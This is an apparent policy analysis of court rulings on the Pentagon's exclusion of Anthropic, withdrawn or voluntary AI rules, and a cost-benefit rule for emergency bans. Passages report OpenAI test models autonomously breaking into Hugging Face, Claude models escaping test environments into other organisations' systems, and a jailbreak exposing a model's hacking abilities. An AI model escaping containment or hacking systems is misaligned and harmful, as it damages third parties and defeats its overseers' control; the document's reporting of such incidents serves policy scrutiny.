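She also struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, which the government admitted had no legal basis. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars if they took full effect. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order went beyond his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts by ordinary means.

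### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk.

The majority saw a risk in how Anthropic designs its models. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and these restrictions had more than once blocked work that government users wanted done (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that press accounts in the court record linked this episode to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt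 whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding.

The majority then had to decide whether a product can be a supply chain risk when its restrictions are disclosed. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the judges gave the words of the 2018 act their plain dictionary meanings, under which "manipulate" means to arrange or control skilfully and "deny" means to decline to grant. On that reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain requests manipulates it so as to deny its function, even if the company has good reasons and hides nothing. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

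That reading also let the majority answer Anthropic's strongest factual point, that it cannot switch off an installed model. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon could not rely on a model "trapped in amber" and would need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one through training.

On the remaining issues, the majority accepted the government's position:

- Hegseth did not have to examine every possible use of Claude by every contractor in search of a milder measure, and could make a "clean break".
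- Any failure to warn Anthropic was harmless. The Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his decision. The need for speed also allowed him to hear the company afterwards.
- Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety is protected speech, but the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term.

Deference to the executive branch mattered most when the judges assessed the evidence and the alternatives. Courts normally accept an agency's reasonable predictions, and CCIA quotes the majority as calling for "more deference" on national security assessments. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that he and Rao had already questioned at the May hearing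 whether a court could second-guess Hegseth.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the act. The act's list of risks includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, so she read "manipulate" to mean something similarly hostile and deceptive. She did not think Congress meant the act to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. Under the majority's reading, she warned, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

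Her reading fits the list better, because a general phrase at the end of a list usually takes its meaning from the items before it. The majority's best textual point is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after using "adversary" in the older law. But "any person" describes who can create the risk and leaves open what that person must do. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, agrees with Henderson and warns that suppliers can no longer be sure which contract terms are safe.

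### Why the results differed

The two courts answered similar questions as follows:

| Question | San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which measures did the court review? | Both social media posts and the section 3252 decision | The exclusion under the 2018 act |
| What counts as a supply chain risk? | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Control of a product by anyone, whatever the motive |
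| What was the main evidence? | Anthropic cannot reach installed models | Anthropic shapes each new version, and Claude had refused government tasks |
| Did the Pentagon have to look harder for milder measures? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic need a hearing first? | Yes | No, a later one was enough |
| Why did the government act? | To punish criticism | Because of a contract term |
| How much did deference matter? | Even full deference could not replace missing evidence | It supported the Pentagon's judgment of the risk |

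The biggest reason the two courts ruled differently is the wording of the two laws. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252. Michael's memo seems to have been the core of the government's case in both courts, so largely the same evidence failed under one law and succeeded under the other.

The breadth of the measures explains part of the remaining difference between the rulings. Lin reviewed a ban that covered agencies with no military role, such as the housing finance regulator, and a boycott that the government could not defend. Government lawyers later told her that even the section 3252 label was narrow and let contractors use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But Hegseth never withdrew his post,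 and more than 100 business customers had asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. The D.C. Circuit considered the simpler question of whether the Pentagon could remove one supplier from its own systems and contracts.

Timing also helped the government in Washington. Anthropic filed a second petition there, and the court joined it to the first in June, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By then Hegseth had considered and rejected the company's objections, so the judges could say that an earlier hearing would have changed nothing. This argument favors agencies that act first, because an official who has publicly committed to a decision is unlikely to reverse it.

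None of this resolves the two constitutional disagreements. The first is about why the government acted. All three appeals judges described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the exclusion in their April order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Hegseth's ultimatum supports them, since his threat depended on a contract term and he would presumably have dropped it if Anthropic had signed. Lin's account better explains the insults and the boycott, which did nothing to protect military systems. Both accounts may be partly right, with the contract dispute leading to the exclusion and anger at the company making the other measures so harsh.

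The second is about urgency. On 18 August the D.C. Circuit found in another case that the Pentagon should have heard Hesai, a Chinese company, before labelling it a Chinese military company. Lin relied on that ruling. Anthropic's case does not seem more urgent, since the Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude.

The judges also differed over how much the government needed the label. Everyone agreed that the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic. The government said that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of its contractors' work, which is a reasonable concern. Lin pointed out that Michael's memo never mentioned this concern and that existing rules appear to cover subcontractors. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and Anthropic said it would keep providing its models at nominal cost during the switch.

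The best argument for the government comes from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting it in Washington, where more than a dozen supported Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. The military does need to know in advance what its tools will refuse to do, but Anthropic had stated its two restrictions openly, so the Pentagon knew about them and could have chosen another supplier.

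The judges' politics do not explain the split neatly. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but Henderson is also a Republican appointee.

### Appeals

Both rulings could still change. The government appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

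## AI measures that were withdrawn, postponed or left voluntary

Governments had been introducing AI rules and then withdrawing or weakening them for three years by the time the two courts ruled on Anthropic. Italy, India and South Korea imposed sudden measures, then lifted or softened them within weeks. The United States and the European Union dropped or postponed some of the rules they had written. The leading companies were therefore largely regulating themselves in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

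### Italy's four-week block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a data breach exposed some ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, used an emergency procedure to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four reasons for the order: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, it had no proper legal basis for training on that data, ChatGPT sometimes gave false answers about individuals, and OpenAI did not check users' ages.

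The Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national regulator restrict the use of data while it investigates. Such a restriction could stop ChatGPT without a ban on the chatbot itself, because a chatbot cannot answer without processing what people type. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and left the service running elsewhere. Anthropic could not do the same in June 2026, because the Commerce Department's order depended on users' nationality as well as their location.

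OpenAI negotiated instead of going to court. It met the regulator's board by video on 5 April, and six days later the board set out nine conditions, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the block lifted. These seven included a public notice about training data, tools for objecting to its use and correcting errors, and an age check when users returned. The other two, an information campaign and a plan for stronger age checks, had later deadlines.

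ChatGPT returned on 28 April. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI gave all European users a form for keeping their chats out of training. The gains were modest, since the age check accepted whatever age a user typed in and OpenAI did not have to retrain its models. But unlike Anthropic in June 2026, OpenAI knew within two weeks exactly what would end the block.

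### How much the block cost programmers

Two economists at Monash University, Kreitmeir and Raschky, used the block as a natural experiment. Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared the change in Italian users' activity with the change among Austrian and French users over the same days, and concluded that Italian output fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered.

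That figure covers only software releases by users who listed an employer. On an average day, 2.4% of these users published a release, and the block lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. The economists found no significant change in their broader measures of output, or among users who listed no employer.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their first paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different result. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on each side of the block. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two days of the block, perhaps because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.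 Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology.

A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated that productivity among developers in Italy fell by 8.7% in the first week. The estimate excludes later weeks because some people were probably reaching ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs). Kreitmeir and Raschky also found signs of this in Google searches for VPNs and use of the anonymity network Tor.

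The studies reach different conclusions about whether the block helped or hurt some programmers, so it probably did them little harm. A similar block would do far more harm in 2026, when AI agents complete whole programming tasks and many companies depend on them.

### The fine that failed in court

The Garante's slower measure ended badly. In November 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The alleged breaches included training without a legal basis, poor transparency and failure to report the March 2023 leak.

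Under the GDPR, a company deals mostly with the regulator in the country of its main EU office when data crosses borders. Ireland's regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had started the penalty proceedings. Judge Damiana Colla held that the Garante should then have handed the case to the Irish regulator, and annulled the Garante's decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

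The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches completed before Ireland took over. Colla replied that a judge would have to examine the merits of each breach just to work out which regulator was in charge. Other European regulators had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland. Colla did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, so the ruling is no evidence that the 2023 block lacked grounds.

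It was the only final GDPR decision of its kind against generative AI in Europe, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Even when another country's regulator is in charge, the GDPR allows national regulators to impose emergency provisional measures on their own territory for up to three months, a limit that amounts to a sunset clause.

### India's two-week permission rule

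In February 2024, Indian ministers objected to an answer Google's chatbot Gemini gave about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. On 1 March, the electronics ministry sent online platforms an advisory telling them to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indians an under-tested or unreliable AI model, to label the model's output as possibly wrong, and to report back within 15 days.

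The ministry cited the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the 2021 rules made under it. These require platforms to take care over unlawful content, but they do not create a licence for AI models. An advisory is not a rule, but this one warned of legal consequences. Start-up founders protested that nobody could know which models counted as under-tested, since every chatbot makes mistakes. On 4 March the deputy minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote on social media that the requirement applied to large platforms, not start-ups.

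On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement but kept the labelling requirement. Users seem to have lost nothing in the meantime, since no major chatbot left the market. Google restricted Gemini's answers about the coming Indian election, but it had announced similar limits for elections worldwide the previous December.

The permission requirement would probably have been even harder to defend in court than the RBI's order to banks, because the RBI at least had clear powers over banks. The ministry avoided a court challenge by correcting the advisory in 14 days, which is unusually quick. The correction also caused little disruption, because no company had yet reorganised its business around the advisory.

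### DeepSeek in 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025, and its free app quickly became one of the most downloaded in the world. The app sent users' data to servers in China. Privacy laws in several countries already covered this.

Italy's Garante asked DeepSeek on 28 January what data it collected. The company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the regulator immediately and indefinitely restricted the company's use of Italians' data. By then the app had disappeared from Italian app stores. But in June, Italy's competition authority opened a case on whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough about false answers, which suggests that Italians were still using the service. The Garante had much less influence over DeepSeek than over OpenAI, which wanted to stay in Europe and offered to cooperate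 within days.

South Korea's privacy commission got more from DeepSeek, which agreed to pause new downloads from 15 February on the commission's recommendation. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed open. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data abroad without their consent, including their prompts, which went to a company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts there and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April, after 72 days.

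Taiwan and Australia barred the app from government systems with no end date. Such bans need little legal authority, since a government may choose its own software. They are also easier to keep in place because they take nothing away from the public.

R1 is an open-weight model, so people could run it on servers outside China without sending DeepSeek anything. This solved the privacy problem that the regulators had chosen to target, so they could reduce that harm without withdrawing the model. The same workaround would be leakage if the concern were a security risk in the model itself.

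### Rules that governments dropped or delayed

The larger rules lasted longer on paper but affected companies less.

| Measure | Legal authority | Main requirements | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110, October 2023 | Defense Production Act of 1950, for the duties on AI developers | Report very large training runs and the results of safety tests to the government | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
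| US chip-export rule, January 2025 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Limits on sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, and licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models | Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply |
| EU duties on high-risk AI | AI Act of 2024 | Risk controls, records and human oversight for AI used in areas such as hiring and credit | In May 2026 lawmakers agreed to postpone the duties, which were due that August, in some cases until 2028 |

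President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) was the only one of the three to have much effect on frontier developers, because officials used it to collect reports from them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports regular but never finalized it, so Trump could end the policy by signing an order on his first day. PPC Land (2026) described his June 2026 order on voluntary testing as a revival of the review he had abolished 17 months earlier.

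The chip rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting American chips through other countries. Chip makers and several friendly governments that faced limits opposed it. Its main requirements never applied, so nobody can measure what it would have prevented, but companies and governments had already spent four months preparing for them.

European lawmakers postponed their rules because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. Paech points out that the delay has a lasting drawback, because the EU exempts systems that companies deploy before the new deadlines.

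### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems and carried out the attack from start to finish. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent reached some internal datasets and several login credentials but, as far as staff could tell, did not tamper with public models or datasets.

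Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm. By the end of the month, Hugging Face had published a 23-page account, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

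Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have disclosed testing incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications.

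### What a binding rule could have changed

Most of the rules governments had dropped or delayed would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in. The EU's high-risk duties concern uses such as hiring. A licence for releasing models would have come too late, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved. The 2023 order would probably have given officials OpenAI's safety-test results, which might have warned them early that its models were good at hacking. Reporting those results would not have kept the models inside their test environment.

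European law had the same gap. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that the break-in fell into a legal grey zone because the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before release. The European Commission also could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until that August.

A rule about test environments could plausibly have helped. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI tightened the security of its test environments after the attack and said this would slow its research while it fixed the flaws. Stronger isolation was therefore possible before the attack, but it would have slowed research. When precautions are voluntary, each company decides whether to accept that delay, even though its rivals may not. An inspector could still have missed the flaws that the models found, so a rule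 would have made a break-in less likely but could not have ruled one out.

Hugging Face spent days not knowing who had attacked it. A duty to tell victims quickly might have shortened that time, depending on when OpenAI noticed the attack. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but lawmakers defined these mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so stolen credentials probably didn't qualify.

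Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would require large developers to be able to throttle or shut down their models. A switch is useful only after somebody realises that a model needs stopping, and Hugging Face noticed this attack before it knew whose model was responsible. According to Parekh, Lieu could not win enough support for the bill, and a House committee chairman expected no vote on AI legislation before 2027.

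### The voluntary commitments of September 2026

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to keep them from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Each company would have an internal team check these controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee both.

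Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. The vice president presented it as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In October the White House task force that oversees the accord told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

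| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Anyone will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the audit itself will be harder to judge because companies have no deadline for finishing one and the minimum standards are internal. The government's own voluntary pre-release testing is also hard to judge because its framework is confidential. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework, in a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

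Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, argues that self-regulation has failed. She cites an investigation by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its staff posed as attackers, and four leading chatbots gave them usable plans for attacking the power grid and for a bombing. Each plan took less than 12 hours. This is strong evidence that voluntary safeguards are weak, but a law alone would not make them reliable, because nobody yet knows how to make a model impossible to jailbreak.

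Companies have taken some costly steps that no law required. By late September OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July, Parekh reports. But the company decided when to stop and when to start again, and outsiders could not hold it to either decision.

### The case for waiting

Early rules can target the wrong thing. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, with uses such as facial recognition in mind. Lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The 2023 US order had a similar weakness. Its reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, well above estimates for any model then on sale. In early 2025, DeepSeek came close to the best American models with less than a tenth of that computation, by outside estimates.

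Tests were also changing quickly, and AISI had to replace its simulated networks within months. If lawmakers had written a test score into a statute in 2024, companies might have spent two years preparing for a test that no longer separated dangerous models from safe ones. Parekh notes that the Commission's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, so it would struggle to keep such a rule up to date.

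These are good reasons to delay rules that depend on measuring a model, but weaker reasons to delay duties to isolate test environments or report break-ins, which officials can write without knowing how capable the next model will be. A reporting duty can still fail to cover the incidents it was meant to cover, as California's definition of an incident suggests, but lawmakers can correct a definition more easily than they can recover information that nobody reported.

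## Where the crypto comparison holds and where it fails

The June 2026 order against Anthropic is the AI measure so far that most closely matches a crypto precedent, India's 2018 order to banks. In both cases officials feared a harm that had not yet happened and used an old power over intermediaries to restrict something legal. When the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) announced its order, its deputy governor, B.P. Kanungo, said that crypto-assets could endanger financial stability if they grew "beyond a critical size", according to domain-b's *RBI bars regulated entities from dealing in virtual currencies* (2018). The US Commerce Department feared that foreign spies might one day use Anthropic's models.

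| | India's order to banks, 2018 | US order to Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who received it | All banks, non-bank lenders and payment companies | One AI company |
| Evidence shown | Three earlier public warnings, with no figures on harm to banks | A letter without specifics and, by Anthropic's account, a verbal description of a jailbreak |
| Notice | None for new business, three months to end existing relationships | None |
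| Breadth | Every banking service for any crypto business | Every foreign person anywhere, which in practice meant every user of two models |
| Time in force | 23 months | 18 days, or 14 for Mythos 5 at listed US organisations |
| How it ended | The Supreme Court set it aside | Commerce withdrew it after Anthropic made commitments |

India's order gave its targets more time to prepare, and the American order caused harm for a much shorter time. Neither had an expiry date. The American order is also easier to bring back, because Lutnick kept the right to reimpose it if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

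Both governments may have known more than they showed. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that no other department had reviewed the order or needed to. Officials went further than Anthropic's account, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access the full hacking abilities of Mythos (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If that is right, the order was much easier to justify than the RBI's, but officials have not published the evidence.

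The American order was weaker than the RBI's in one respect, because it covered a single company. The Supreme Court of India (2020) discussed a British case in which the Treasury had barred an Iranian bank, Bank Mellat, from doing business in Britain. Britain's Supreme Court found this disproportionate by five votes to four, because the Treasury had not explained why it singled out one bank when the risk applied to banking in general. The RBI avoided that problem by treating all banks alike. Commerce could answer that no rival model matched Mythos, which would be a good reason if officials had tested the rivals.

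### Turning the technology off

A hosted model runs on its maker's servers, and only a few companies make the best models. Anthropic took both models offline within five hours of Lutnick's letter. No crypto measure worked that completely. More than half of Chinese mining survived the 2021 ban or came back, and Indian traders kept trading through private bank transfers.

Crypto was never as hard to control as its supporters claimed. *Digital Asset Regulation* (Werbach, 2023) points out that most blockchain systems keep central points, such as exchanges, where a government can apply rules. But bitcoin's ledger would keep working if every exchange closed, whereas customers can't use Fable 5 without Anthropic's servers.

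Taking a model offline does not remove a dangerous skill if other models have it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two ways to decide when a model needs controls. An incremental-risk approach considers how much the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, while a capability-based approach controls any model that has a dangerous skill. Hoefer thinks both are defensible but expects agencies to drift towards the capability-based approach because it is easier to administer. The incremental-risk approach requires an agency to know what every rival model can do, and that changes monthly.

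A ban on open-weight models would leak as China's mining ban did, and probably faster. A Chinese miner had to ship machines abroad and find a new electricity supply, while anyone who has downloaded a model can copy it at almost no cost. Researchers could also use Bitcoin's public ledger to see computing power disappear in June 2021 and return by December. Nobody can count private copies of an AI model, so a government that banned one would not know how well the ban was working. It could still order websites to remove the files, or ask cloud companies not to run the model, since the largest models need expensive hardware. Those measures would deter cautious users, as similar obstacles kept cautious Chinese households away from foreign crypto exchanges, but criminal groups and foreign intelligence services would mostly get past them.

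### Who gets hurt and who knows first

Crypto losses fell mostly on people who had chosen to buy. Werbach cites US complaints from October 2020 to May 2021, in which nearly 7,000 people reported losing $80 million to crypto scams, with a median loss of $1,900. Some people who hadn't bought crypto were also harmed, such as the Kazakhs whose power failed after crypto miners arrived, but they were the exception.

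Someone harmed by an AI-assisted break-in may never have used the model. Hugging Face, for example, was not OpenAI's customer in the test that went wrong. Public warnings like the RBI's and the disclosures that US securities law requires can help a person who is thinking of buying bitcoin, but they don't protect a hospital from hackers. The argument for acting early is therefore stronger for AI hacking skills than it was for crypto, but no stronger for harms that users choose to risk themselves, as in many everyday uses of chatbots.

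Some of the damage from AI may also be permanent. Telegram returned about 70% of its investors' money, but Hoefer notes that a government cannot take back a capability after it has spread. Emergency measures can also do permanent damage. Zebpay closed its exchange 17 months before the Indian court ruled, and the ruling could not restore that lost time.

Governments also learn about crypto and AI dangers differently. Crypto prices were public, so officials could see a boom when everyone else did, although companies such as Terraform hid the most important facts. An AI company usually tests a model before any official sees it. Amazon found the Fable 5 jailbreak, and OpenAI was the one that could tell Hugging Face whose models had attacked it.

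Depending on companies for information is risky. The Yale law professor Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, gives the example of Basel II, an international agreement that let banks use their own risk ratings to calculate how much capital they needed. It failed badly in the 2008 crisis. Companies may also be wrong or self-interested. Amazon, for example, both invests in Anthropic and sells its own AI models. But government testing would not have been enough. Anthropic says that US officials, AISI and outside firms helped it test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and Amazon still found a flaw within days. Officials need reports from companies, and they will get fewer if each report may lead to a worldwide shutdown.

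### A rule for deciding whether to act

An official with a few hours to decide can at least list what the decision depends on. The earlier formula for overreaction compared a ban's cost with the harm it prevents. The version below adds time, the courts and the cost of starting and stopping a ban. All the figures are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the danger is real | 0.05 |
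| *L* | Loss per day if it is real | $2 billion |
| *s* | Share of that loss the measure stops | 0.5 |
| *C* | Cost of the measure per day | $30 million |
| *T* | Length of the measure in days | 18 |
| *q* | Chance that a court voids it at once | 0 or 0.5 |
| *F* | One-off cost of imposing and undoing it | $200 million |

*L* is the daily loss here, but it stood for leakage in the earlier formula. Here, *s* is one minus the leakage.

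Acting pays when

(1 − *q*) × *T* × (*p* × *s* × *L* − *C*) > *F*

Each day the measure prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.5 × $2 billion, or $50 million, and costs $30 million. The net gain is $20 million a day, or $360 million over 18 days. If no court intervenes, this exceeds the $200 million one-off cost. If the chance of an immediate court defeat is 0.5, the expected gain halves to $180 million, which is less than the one-off cost. If the measure stops only a fifth of the loss, it prevents $20 million a day at a cost of $30 million, so it isn't worthwhile whatever the courts do.

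With no legal risk, the measure must last more than 10 days to recover its one-off cost, and *p* must be above about 4.1%. At 18 days and a *p* of 5%, it breaks even only if *q* stays below about 44%.

Once the measure has started, the losses from imposing it have already occurred, and the losses from undoing it will come whenever it ends. Only the daily gains and losses still matter, so with these figures the measure is worth continuing as long as *p* stays above 3%. New evidence should change the answer quickly, and officials should repeat the calculation every day or two.

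In the June case, the dispute was mostly about *s*, which was close to zero if other models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, and may have been close to one if they could not. If *s* were zero, no value of *p* would justify the order. An agency that takes the capability-based approach in effect assumes *s* is one without checking.

The rule assumes that the daily loss and the daily cost are constant, and that a dollar of loss counts the same whoever bears it. It also treats *q* as independent of the other numbers, although an official who cannot show evidence for *p* and *s* is more likely to lose in court.

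Courts are a further complication because they rarely act "at once". India's Supreme Court left the RBI's order in force for 23 months. Judge Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic filed, which was fast, but an 18-day order would have been nearly over by then. It would therefore be better to define *q* as the chance that a court would find the order unlawful if it had time to rule. Otherwise, an official could accurately set *q* at zero for any short order. For the June order, the chance of being found unlawful was substantial. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. The opinions were still on the department's website.

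### How permanent harm changes the result

The rule so far counts only losses that build up day by day. Suppose a real danger would also cause a single permanent loss, *K*, because attackers would copy secrets that nobody could make secret again. The measure prevents a share *s* of that loss too, and the condition becomes

(1 − *q*) × [*T* × (*p* × *s* × *L* − *C*) + *p* × *s* × *K*] > *F*

If *K* is $10 billion, the extra term is 0.05 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $250 million. The measure that failed when *q* was 0.5 now has an expected gain of $305 million and is worth taking. The leakier measure, with *s* at 0.2, still fails even if no court intervenes, because it loses $180 million over the 18 days and prevents only $100 million of permanent harm. A large enough *K* would justify even that measure. Since an official could justify almost anything by imagining a terrible enough outcome, someone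 else should check the estimate of *K*.

### The case for precaution

Officials may have no basis for choosing *p*. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risks with known odds. Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) examines what regulators should do in such cases, using AI as one example.

When officials know the range of possible outcomes but not the odds, they can often use a break-even analysis. A rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits between $150 million and $5 billion is worth having whatever the odds within that range. The 4.1% threshold above works similarly, since an official only has to judge whether *p* is higher than that.

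A stricter approach is maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, one choice brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Nobody knows the odds, and most people would sensibly take the second. Gardiner takes his conditions for using maximin from John Rawls: the odds are unknown, the chooser cares little about the extra gains, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls AI a prime example of a technology that needs this kind of precaution and argues for it over waiting for better numbers.

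Sunstein is more doubtful because people care about the gains, and removing every worst case from AI would also remove large benefits to health and income. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much we would give up by taking the precaution. By that test, a long ban is not easy to defend, but a short pause is, particularly when customers lose as little as most probably did in June.

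A precaution can also create dangers. For two weeks, the June order stopped Mythos 5's users from looking for security holes in their own software. If foreign hackers had equally good tools by then, the pause helped them. Officials who plan for the worst case therefore have to consider the worst that could happen if they act, as well as if they don't.

Sunstein also concedes that regulators are rarely completely ignorant of the odds. Officials were not in June, when they had AISI's test results, Amazon's report and, if Kessler is right, their own assessment. They could have estimated a rough range for *p* and, more usefully, for *s*.

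### The case for waiting

The opposite view draws on the idea of a real option in finance, which is the right, without the obligation, to make an investment later. The option is valuable because the investor may learn something in the meantime. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, applies this idea to AI bills and argues that rewriting the rules for every innovation is likely to produce bad rules.

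With the invented figures, waiting is better if a three-day test would settle whether the danger is real and the permanent $10 billion loss could not happen during the test. Acting now and lifting the measure if the test finds nothing wastes the $200 million one-off cost in 95 cases out of 100, an expected waste of $190 million. Waiting avoids that waste but gives up three days of net gain, or $60 million, so it comes out $130 million ahead. If the permanent loss could happen during those three days, waiting also gives up $250 million of expected protection and ends up $120 million behind.

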